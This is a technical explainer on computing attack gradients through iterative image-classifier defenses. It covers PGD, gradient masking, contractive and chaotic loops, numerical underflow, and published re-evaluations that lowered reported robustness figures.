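# Computing attack gradients through defenses that loop

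## Defenses that loop, and the gradient an attacker needs

An iterative defense is an image classifier, or a preprocessing stage in front of one, that applies the same step repeatedly. Some of these defenses clean an image a little at a time. Others run a network until its internal state stops changing, or pass signals back from later layers to earlier ones for several rounds. Their designers hope that the repetition will undo small malicious changes to the image. Testing whether it does requires attacking the defense, and the strongest attacks usually follow a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's error grows as that pixel changes. Computing this gradient through a long loop is hard, and more than one research team has mistaken a failure to compute it for proof that the defense worked.

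### Adversarial examples and the rules of the attack

An image with such a malicious change is called an adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for changes that raised a network's prediction error, and found hardly perceptible ones that made it misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. In a common example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network recognises a panda but misclassifies a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first.

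A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, which is harder. The attacker is usually assumed to be white-box, meaning they know the whole defense and all its weights. Cryptography follows the same principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything but the key is public. Random numbers that a defense draws afresh for each image may play the part of the key, so a white-box attacker knows how the defense draws them but not which values will come up.

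The attacker is limited mainly by the size of the change to the input. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255. This means each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, used this budget for all but one of the nine iterative defenses they re-examined. Carlini and colleagues concede that few real attackers would keep to such a limit, but they defend it because it makes robustness well defined and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too.

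Within the budget, the attack is an optimization problem. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ its true label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), makes one jump: it moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, with the update

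$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^k), y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500 and the step size is 0.01. Three steps upward bring it to 0.530. A fourth would bring it to 0.540, but the projection returns it to 0.531. The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, not its size.

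PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. But they tested plain feedforward networks, whose gradients are easy to compute correctly, so their results give little evidence of how PGD behaves when its gradients are wrong.

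Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss a change that would fool the classifier, and the image then counts as correctly labeled whatever the reason for the miss. Croce and colleagues re-examined nine defenses, including a purifier that runs an iterative generative model on the image before classifying it. Its designers had reported 69.71% robust accuracy in 2021; the re-evaluation lowered this to 33.7%, and a better attack might lower it further.

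One remedy is to try several different kinds of attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two variants of PGD with two other attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. This tightens the bound on robust accuracy, but an image that survives all four may still be vulnerable to another attack. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), an earlier re-evaluation had noted cases in which AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy.

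### Backpropagation, from the last step to the first

Every PGD step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The obvious way to compute it through an iterative defense is to unroll the loop into a deep network with one layer per iteration, then differentiate that network.

Let $z_t$ be the state of the loop after $t$ steps, with $z_0 = x$, and let the last state $z_T$ go to the classifier. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $z_{t+1}$ with respect to $z_t$: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the $i$-th number of the new state changes with the $j$-th number of the old one. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_T$. The chain rule then gives

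$$\nabla_x L = J_0^\top J_1^\top \cdots J_{T-1}^\top\, g.$$

Backpropagation evaluates this expression from right to left. It multiplies the vector $g$ by the transposed Jacobian of the last step, multiplies the result by that of the step before, and continues until it reaches the image. This order avoids multiplying Jacobians together, which would take far more computation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so if the state has the same size, one Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries, and multiplying two of them in the ordinary way takes some 29 billion multiplications. Software never builds these matrices and computes only the product of each one with the current vector, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the step itself.

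The Jacobian of each loop iteration depends on the state at that iteration, so the attacker must still keep all the states in memory or recompute them during the backward pass. PGD also needs a new gradient at every step, so attacking a single image with 100 PGD steps against a loop of 100 iterations takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes through the loop body.

### Where the image enters the loop

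The product above describes a loop that starts from the input,

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_{t+1} = F(z_t).$$

The image is the first state, and the loop never sees it again. In an input-injected loop the image comes in afresh at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x).$$

The gradient then has a different shape. Let $A_t$ be the derivative of step $t$ with respect to the state and $B_t$ its derivative with respect to the image. Each step passes on the old dependence on the image, multiplied by $A_t$, and adds a new one:

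$$\frac{dz_{t+1}}{dx} = A_t\,\frac{dz_t}{dx} + B_t.$$

If the starting state does not depend on the image (often it is all zeros), working through all $T$ steps gives a sum,

$$\frac{dz_T}{dx} = B_{T-1} + A_{T-1}B_{T-2} + A_{T-1}A_{T-2}B_{T-3} + \cdots + A_{T-1}\cdots A_1 B_0.$$

The image affects the output through $T$ routes. The longest passes through the whole loop and the shortest through only the last step.

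Most purifiers start from the input. In diffusion-based purification, for example, the defense adds noise to the image, and a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, then removes it step by step. The classifier receives only the cleaned image, and the original is not used after the noise is added.

Equilibrium networks need input injection, meaning that the layer receives the image $x$ at every step. Such a network applies one layer $F$ repeatedly until the state reaches a fixed point $z^*$, where $z^* = F(z^*, x)$, and it classifies from that state. If the layer did not receive the image, and every starting state led to the same fixed point, the network would classify every image the same way.

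Recurrent feedback classifiers come in both varieties, even among those based on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones and use the error to correct themselves. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds this kind of feedback to two existing image classifiers. At the initial settings, the first layer's update gives a weight of 0.8 to the signal from the image, 0.1 to the prediction from the layer above and 0.1 to the layer's own previous state, with a small correction for the prediction error. The same image feeds every update, so the loop is input-injected.

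Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a classifier called CNN-F that works differently. A few ordinary layers encode the image as a set of features $h_0$. From then on each round moves the features part of the way towards the network's own reconstruction of them,

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t),$$

where $g_{t+1}$ is the reconstruction and $\eta$ the step size. The image does not appear in this update, so the loop starts from the input, or strictly from an encoding of it. The name of an architecture is therefore a poor guide; an attacker has to read the update rule.

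### One number, a hundred steps

The difference is easiest to see when the state is a single number. Take a step that multiplies the state by $a = 0.9$ and run it 100 times. If the loop starts from the input, the result is $z_{100} = 0.9^{100}x$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Now let the step add the input back each time, $z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t + x$, with $z_0 = 0$. The derivative becomes a geometric sum,

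$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^{99} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{100}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 10.$$

The two loops have the same factor and number of steps, yet the derivative of the second is some 376,000 times larger because the image enters that loop at every step and each entry adds a term to the derivative. The last entry contributes 1, and the one before it contributes 0.9. The first entry passes through 99 further steps and contributes about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly the same as the first loop's entire derivative.

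Both derivatives are correct. Perturbing $x$ by the full budget of 8/255 changes the output of the loop that starts from the input by less than a millionth, and the output of the input-injected loop by about 0.31. In exact arithmetic, PGD would get the right sign from either derivative. But real states have thousands of components, and a Jacobian can shrink some directions while stretching others, so the gradient at the image may be badly distorted.

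### When the gradient is no use

Some defenses resist gradient attacks only because they leave the attacker without a useful gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking. One simple case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to the image doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero or missing even though adversarial examples still exist. The same work tested a handwritten-digit network trained to withstand small changes of 0.15 per pixel. When the attacker used the network's own gradient and allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel, about 10% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker built examples of the same size on a separate substitute network, about 39% succeeded.

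*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it. The paper distinguishes three types.

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are incorrect, because the defense contains an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable.
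- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defense randomizes the image or the network. A gradient from a single run is then a poor estimate of the true one.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computation. Athalye and colleagues trace them mainly to defenses that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, which makes an extremely deep network once someone unrolls it. The scalar loop with factor 0.9 shows the vanishing case; with a factor of 1.1, the derivative after 100 steps would be about 13,800.

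A single loop can have all three problems. Diffusion-based purification takes many steps and adds noise, and a purifier that projects its state back into a permitted range at each step also adds an awkward derivative. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, has excluded models with zero gradients, randomized models and models that optimize during inference because its standardized attacks cannot evaluate them reliably.

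In the CNN-F experiments of 2020, Huang and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, once with the gradient through all the iterations and once with the gradient of the first pass only, as if there were no loop. With its outputs averaged over the iterations, the adversarially trained model kept 55.0% robust accuracy against the attack through the loop and 48.7% against the attack that ignored it. The gap is well beyond the spread over three runs. An attack that uses the full, correct gradient should hardly do worse than one that uses only part of it, so the 55.0% reflects a weakness of the attack. The team blamed the depth of the unrolled network and their approximations for its non-differentiable activations. The approximations seem the more likely cause, since this model ran for only two iterations. To their credit, the team also reported the lowest score over all their attacks.

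Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues explain in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that a model is safe only if no adversarial image exists within the budget, and that breaking the gradient does not remove any of those images.

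An attacker who faces a loop can therefore compute the exact gradient, approximate it, or do without it. Croce and colleagues took different approaches to different defenses. Against a purifier that takes a single gradient step at test time, they ran a variant of PGD directly, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%. Against a longer loop, which made inference about 40 times slower, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forwards but differentiates a simpler function. This lowered robust accuracy from 52.65% to 43.8%. Against a third defense, they used an attack that uses no gradient, only the model's predicted label. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the underlying classifier without the defense.

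## Contractive loops and shrinking gradients

The scalar loop that multiplied its state by 0.9 lost almost all of its derivative in 100 steps. A loop over whole images can do the same. Many designers of iterative defenses want it to, because a step that draws states together should also draw an attacked image back towards the original. A step $F$ is contractive if some constant $L$ below 1 satisfies

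$$\|F(u) - F(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

for every pair of states $u$ and $v$, where the bars measure ordinary Euclidean length. (This $L$ is a fixed number and has nothing to do with the loss.) Running the step again multiplies the distance by at most $L$ again, so after $T$ steps two states are at most $L^T$ times as far apart as they were at the start.

The gradient obeys the same bound. Let $v$ differ from $u$ by a tiny amount in some direction $d$. The inequality then says that the Jacobian $J$ of the step cannot stretch any direction by more than $L$, so that $\|Jd\| \le L\|d\|$. A matrix and its transpose have the same largest stretching factor, so the bound also covers the transposed Jacobians of the backward pass. Backpropagation through a loop that starts from the input multiplies the gradient $g$ at the final state by $T$ of these matrices. The gradient $g_0$ that reaches the image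 therefore satisfies

$$\|g_0\| \le L^T\,\|g\|.$$

After 100 steps, at most 0.003% of the length of $g$ is left if $L = 0.9$, and at most a fraction of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ if $L = 0.5$.

A defense that contracted everywhere would be very stable but almost useless. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55.4 apart in Euclidean distance, when one is all black and the other all white. After 100 steps with $L = 0.9$, they are within 0.0015 of each other. The largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows has length 1.74, and the loop shrinks it to less than 0.00005. The same guarantee applies to both differences, so it doesn't help the classifier tell an attack from a change of subject. A classifier could magnify its input about 38,000 times to recover the lost differences, but this would magnify the attack and $g$ by the same factor. A useful purifier has to contract in some places and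 keep images apart in others.

An input-injected loop avoids this problem because the image enters again at every step. If the derivative of each step with respect to the image stretches no direction by more than $b$, the terms of the sum in the previous section have lengths of at most $b$, $bL$, $bL^2$ and so on, and the total cannot exceed $b/(1-L)$. Only the contributions from the earliest steps fade. In the scalar example, the derivative is 6.5 after 10 steps and 9.95 after 50, and it converges to 10. For a network, the limit is the implicit gradient, which an attacker can compute from the fixed point alone.

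This argument requires the step to be contractive, which ordinary equilibrium networks don't guarantee. Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) found in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* that adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked images, made these networks need more steps to converge. In some configurations, they no longer reached a fixed point.

### Insensitive or merely flat

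A gradient close to zero describes the output only in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the image, while the attack budget covers a much larger one. The output may hardly change anywhere within the budget, in which case no attack can succeed and the defense is robust. Or it may be flat around the image and change sharply a short distance away. The change in output between $x$ and $x + \delta$ is the integral of the derivative along the path between them, so a small derivative at $x$ does not limit that change. The contraction bound limits it only because the bound holds at every state.

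Gradient masking by flat functions has distorted robustness scores as well as hindered attacks. CLEVER samples gradients around an image to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool the network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) blocks the gradient with a staircase function, which is flat on each step and jumps between steps, and concludes that the score gives no true lower bound on the perturbation needed.

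Contraction can also make a network truly less sensitive, at least in part. A neural ODE is a network that outputs how fast the state should change, and a numerical solver uses this to update the state over many small steps. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) trained such networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that favours contraction. To check whether the penalty had merely hidden the gradient, it built adversarial images on an identical network trained without the penalty and fed them to the contractive one. At a perturbation size of 0.03, accuracy was 89.3% on these transferred images and 64.9% under PGD run directly on the contractive network. The direct attack was much stronger, so its gradients were clearly of some use. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that there was no masking, because images built on a poor stand-in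 would also transfer badly. The 64.9% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and it shows that the penalty made the network less sensitive but not insensitive.

### A loop with two wells

The flat case is easy to build with a single number. Take the step

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + 0.1\,(z_t - z_t^3), \qquad z_0 = x.$$

The loop has fixed points at 0, 1 and −1. A state slightly above 0 moves up to 1, and a state slightly below 0 moves down to −1. After 100 steps, the output is effectively the sign of the starting point. This is a crude model of a purifier that pulls every image towards the nearest clean one.

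The derivative of one step is $1.1 - 0.3z^2$. It is 0.8 at the bottom of either well and 1.1 on the ridge. So the step contracts near the wells and expands wherever $z$ lies between about −0.58 and 0.58. For a state that sits at the bottom of a well throughout, the derivative after 100 steps is $0.8^{100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$. On the ridge it is $1.1^{100} \approx 1.4 \times 10^4$. Other starting points fall in between:

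| Starting point $x$ | State after 100 steps | Derivative of that state with respect to $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13,781 |
| 0.001 | 0.9989 | about 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.999999 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.5 | 1 (to nine digits) | $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 1 | 1 | $2.0 \times 10^{-10}$ |

Suppose the class is the sign of the final state, and the attacker has the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. An input of 0.5 is safe because no allowed change reaches the ridge, but an input of 0.02 is vulnerable. Subtracting the full budget from 0.02 gives −0.011, and the output goes from 0.999999 to −0.999996. The average slope over that stretch is 64, but the derivative is about 0.0001 at one end and 0.0008 at the other, because nearly all of the change happens in a narrow band between them.

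With a step size of 0.01, an attack that moves in proportion to the gradient changes the input by about a millionth at each step and would take some 4,000 steps to reach the ridge. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves the input from 0.02 to 0.01 to 0 to −0.01 and flips the answer in three steps.

PGD can also be made to stall. After 600 steps of the loop, the derivative at 0.02 is about $4 \times 10^{-53}$, which is below the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. If the hardware replaces such tiny values with zero, as it can be set to do for speed, PGD receives a gradient of exactly zero and never leaves 0.02. The perturbation of −0.031 still flips the answer. A uniformly random start within the budget would land on the far side of the ridge 18% of the time, but only because this example has one dimension. An image has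 thousands of dimensions, and a random change rarely points towards the border.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) finds a similar landscape in trained networks. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average rate, per unit of time, at which a tiny difference between two inputs grows as it passes through the network, measured in the direction of fastest growth. In the double well, with one step as the unit of time, it is the logarithm of the derivative, divided by 100, which is 0.095 on the ridge and −0.22 in the wells. The paper connects ridges of high values to adversarial vulnerability and trains the network to suppress them, which replaces the steep border between the classes with a band of low confidence. But like the gradient it comes from, the exponent at a single image describes only the immediate surroundings of that image. At 0.02 it is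 −0.09, which suggests that differences shrink, although the border is well within the budget.

### What the sign ignores

Multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any entry. A PGD step that uses only the signs is therefore the same size for a gradient of $10^{-30}$ as for a gradient of 1, so contraction by itself doesn't weaken the attack. Shrinking does harm only when numerical error destroys the sign or when the true gradient is zero.

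The 600-step loop loses its gradient to underflow. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. A gradient that is multiplied by 0.5 at each step reaches that size in 126 steps. With a factor of 0.8 it takes 392 steps, and with 0.9 it takes 829. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many programs use to save memory, a factor of 0.8 exhausts the available range in about 75 steps. For a loop that starts from the input, the attacker can avoid underflow by rescaling the gradient to length 1 after each step of the backward pass. This changes the final gradient only by a positive factor, which PGD discards anyway. In an input-injected loop, the backward pass adds together contributions from different steps, so the attacker also has to keep track of the rescaling factors.

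Rounding error is a subtler problem, because a loop seldom shrinks all directions equally. Suppose each step multiplies one direction by 0.8 and another by 0.9, and the true gradient lies entirely along the first. 32-bit arithmetic makes a relative error of around $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and some of that error falls along the second direction, where it shrinks more slowly than the gradient. After about 141 steps the error is as large as the true gradient, and from then on PGD follows the error. Rescaling does not help, because it enlarges both equally.

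The loss can also saturate before the gradient enters the loop. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the network's final scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the predicted probabilities round to exactly those values, this gradient is zero, and backpropagation then gives a zero gradient for the image.

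Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in ordinary networks with no loop and no defense. Their classifiers decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. On a standard 20-layer network trained on plain bubbles, all 1,000 images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step. The average confidence was 1.0 for the right class and 0.0 for the wrong one. A small three-layer network behaved the same way on the filled bubbles. On the empty ones, its average probability for the wrong class was about $10^{-21}$, which was enough to keep all 500 first-step gradients nonzero. Mahmood and colleagues trace the zeros to 32-bit arithmetic and to a faster, less precise number format that their software uses by default. They avoided the problem by computing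 the loss from the raw scores, before these become probabilities.

Rescaling and a better loss function recover the sign of a gradient when floating-point error has erased it. They don't help when the output is exactly constant around the image, for example because the defense rounds its final state to one of a few stored patterns. The gradient is then zero even in exact arithmetic, so an attacker must differentiate a different function or use a gradient-free attack.

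### Gradients in networks with long memories

Few papers plot the size of the input gradient against the number of iterations, which would show directly how fast it shrinks. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) provides an early measurement from an attack on a recurrent network that reads raw audio one stretch at a time. Each stretch enters the loop once, so earlier stretches pass through more iterations. The derivative of the loss was close to zero for the first 60,000 audio samples, even though the network used LSTM layers, which are designed to preserve information over long sequences. The paper derives this shrinkage from the product of Jacobians and concludes that gradient attacks will fail on those samples. The plot alone doesn't show whether such attacks would miss a real weakness. The gradient would also be close to zero if the network's output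 didn't depend on the start of the recording, and then an attacker would have nothing to find there.

Researchers also often attribute failed attacks on image classifiers to vanishing gradients, sometimes without measuring the gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that use ten optimization steps to fit a small network that reproduces the image, then classify the network's parameters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, clean accuracy was 89.1%. With a budget of 32/256, PGD through all ten steps left 48% accuracy, whereas attacks that differentiated through only five steps at a time left 34% to 37%. Shor and colleagues attribute the weakness of the full attack to vanishing gradients.

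The shrinking-gradient explanation is doubtful. The loop has only ten steps, and the fitting procedure compares its reconstruction with the image at every step. This makes the loop input-injected, so the image's influence from the last few steps should reach the output even if its influence from the first steps does not. A smaller gradient alone would also not weaken an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. Rounding, or a gradient that is correct at the image but misleading further away, would fit the numbers equally well.

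Shor and colleagues also suggest that the fitting loop removes the perturbation, because it reproduces the broad shape of the image and misses fine detail. That would make the defense truly insensitive to the perturbation. But this cannot be the full explanation at the largest budget, where accuracy fell to 5% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradient. Perturbations that fool the classifier clearly survive the loop there. At 4/256, accuracy was 80.8% under AutoAttack and 77% under the best of the team's own attacks, and removal of the perturbation may explain some of that robustness.

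### Raising confidence without moving the border

A defense can produce the flat landscape of the double well on purpose, with only two iterations. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, started from the observation that an attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Their defense does the reverse. It asks the classifier $f$ for a label, changes the image so as to raise the confidence in that label, and classifies the result. The change $\gamma$ starts at zero and follows

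$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\gamma}\,\mathcal{L}\left(f(x+\gamma^k),\, \hat{y}\right)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\hat{y}$ the label that $f$ gives to the image as it arrived. They used two steps with $\alpha = 0.15$, so each step moves a pixel by almost five times the attacker's whole budget. No retraining is needed, and the defense can sit in front of any classifier.

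In the reported results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the defense raised the strongest tested classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21%. All five robustly trained classifiers gained between 18 and 21 points. The defense also helped against attacks that use only the model's output scores. Against one of these, an ordinary classifier with no robust training had 4.8% accuracy without the defense and 72.7% with it.

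The defense pushes an image further into whatever class region it already occupies, so the label should stay the same. If $f$ labels an attacked image wrongly, the defense increases confidence in the wrong label. The defended classifier then has the same decision boundary as $f$ and fails on the same images, so a model that was almost defenseless cannot have become robust. But confidence is now close to its maximum almost everywhere, so PGD faces a saturated loss and score-based attacks get nearly identical scores wherever they query.

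Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools $f$ also fools the defended version. They regard an attacker who exploits this as the least realistic kind, because commercial services usually hide the workings of their models, and they argue that defenses should also be tested against weaker attackers. They also prove a theorem about SimBA, an attack that tries small changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Under their assumptions, SimBA needs more queries against the defended classifier, and in some cases it never succeeds. The theorem is about how many queries this one score-based attack needs, not whether adversarial images exist.

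Croce and colleagues reduced this defense's accuracy under attack from 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the classifier alone. They used RayS, an attack that sees only predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per image. Because RayS needs less information than score-based attacks and still removed the whole gain, the result weakens the argument based on realistic attackers. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and reported 86.0% with and without the defense. Croce and colleagues point out that this is so close to the clean accuracy of 88.0% that the attack was probably misused or stopped too early.

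Perturbations made by a PGD variant on the undefended classifier did better than RayS, leaving 63.7% accuracy in both cases. AutoAttack gives a tighter bound, having already reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 60.53% in the original paper. This figure also applies to the defended classifier because the two have the same decision boundary, apart from rare images whose label changes through numerical error. The defense makes each classification about eight times slower.

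## Expanding loops, exploding gradients and numerical noise

When the steps of a loop stretch small differences, the product of Jacobians grows, as it did on the ridge of the double well. In a network, the gradient that reaches the image can be millions of times larger than the gradient at the final state. Injecting the image at every step does not prevent this growth, because the earliest injections dominate the sum. If each step multiplies small differences by 1.1, then over 100 steps the first injection contributes about 12,500 to the derivative and the last contributes 1.

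### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small differences grow on average. Let $\delta_0$ be a tiny difference between two starting states and $\delta_T$ the difference after $T$ steps. Then

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{|\delta_T|}{|\delta_0|}.$$

The finite-time exponent in the previous section is the same average over a limited number of steps. When the state is a single number, $\lambda$ is the long-run average of $\ln|F'(z_t)|$, so steps that shrink differences can offset steps that stretch them. With many dimensions there are several exponents, and the largest one sets the long-run growth rate of almost any small starting difference.

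Differences shrink when the exponent is negative and grow roughly as $e^{\lambda T}$ when it is positive. If the exponent is positive and the states also stay within a bounded range, the loop is usually chaotic, and two nearly identical inputs end up in unrelated states. Repeatedly multiplying by 1.1 gives a positive exponent but isn't chaotic, because the state grows without bound.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that diffusion-based purification can run a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, and that backpropagating through the resulting thousands of layers could make gradients vanish or explode. Whether they do depends on the exponent as well as the number of steps. An exponent of 0.001 per step multiplies a difference by only 2.7 over 1,000 steps, while an exponent of 0.1 multiplies it by 22,000 over 100 steps.

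### A loop that doubles every difference

The logistic map is a standard example of chaos. Its step is

$$z_{t+1} = 4z_t(1-z_t), \qquad z_0 = x,$$

with $x$ between 0 and 1. The derivative of one step is $4 - 8z$, which can be anything from −4 to 4. Starting from $x = 0.3$, the first four derivatives are 1.6, −2.72, −0.30 and −3.95, so the third step shrinks differences and the others stretch them.

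The average becomes clear if one writes $z = \sin^2\theta$. Since $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta$, each step just doubles the angle. Differences in the angle double every time, and the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The derivative after $T$ steps has the size

$$\left|\frac{dz_T}{dx}\right| = 2^T\sqrt{\frac{z_T(1-z_T)}{x(1-x)}}.$$

For $x = 0.3$ and ten steps this is 455, which is below $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ because the final state, 0.043, is close to the edge of its range.

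The loop doubles rounding errors at each step too. A 32-bit rounding error is typically about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, or $2^{-24}$, so one made at the start grows to order one after about 24 steps. After that, the computed path no longer resembles the path that exact arithmetic would follow from the same input. Backpropagation evaluates each Jacobian at the computed states, so it returns a gradient for the computed path. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic delays the problem only until about step 53.

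| Steps | Typical derivative | Distance over which the derivative predicts the output | Effect of an initial rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.031, the usual attack budget | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 8 | 256 | 0.004, one level of an 8-bit pixel | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 16 | 65,536 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.004 |
| 24 | 17 million | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | about 1 |

The third column is one divided by the derivative, which is the input change at which a straight-line prediction has the output changing by 1. The output cannot change by more than 1, so the prediction must fail for any larger input change.

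*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites the shadowing lemma, a result that in certain chaotic systems a path computed with rounding errors stays close to some exact path. The computed gradient may then be nearly correct for an input very close to the attacker's. This helps little when neighbouring inputs have unrelated gradients.

Rounding also affects the defender. The same program on the same hardware usually repeats its rounding errors exactly, but a different graphics card or batch size can change the order of additions and so the last digit of the result. After a few dozen doublings, this difference could change the predicted class of an unaltered image.

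### Sensitive to the input, hard to steer

Suppose a classifier reports whether $z_{10}$ is above 0.5. At $x = 0.3$, $z_{10}$ is 0.043, so the classifier reports "below". Lowering $x$ by about 0.0005, a sixtieth of the 8/255 budget, flips the answer. Across the whole budget, $z_{10}$ crosses 0.5 about 45 times. The large derivative correctly reflects this sensitivity, and the classifier has no robustness.

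A PGD attack may still struggle. The derivative at 0.3 is −455, so the attacker is right to lower $x$, but a step of 0.01 is about twenty times too long. Over that distance, linear extrapolation gives a change of 4.55 in an output that must stay between 0 and 1. The output actually oscillates through about three and a half cycles and ends up almost unrelated to the value the attacker was aiming for.

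In one dimension this hardly protects the defense, because about half the inputs within the budget give the wrong answer and a random guess succeeds half the time. With a real image, as with the double well, random guesses rarely work, so PGD may wander without finding the bad direction, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

Smaller steps help only up to a certain number of iterations. With ten iterations of the logistic map, an attacker can still use steps of 0.0005, but after 24 the gradient is useful only over a distance about the size of a rounding error. If the attacker must submit an ordinary 8-bit image, the limit comes after fewer iterations, because the smallest possible change to a colour value is 1/255.

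However, a chaotic loop inside a classifier does not necessarily make the labels chaotic. The loop might amplify differences that don't affect the classifier's output, such as the texture of a background. The label's sensitivity depends on the gradient of the loss, which combines the loop's Jacobians with the classifier's own gradient.

### Clipping repairs the size

Gradient clipping is the usual remedy for exploding gradients when training recurrent networks. It replaces a gradient $g$ that is longer than some limit $c$ with

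$$\frac{c}{\|g\|}\,g,$$

which has length $c$ and the same direction. Normalizing does the same to every gradient, long or short. Sign-based PGD discards the size anyway, so clipping the final gradient changes nothing.

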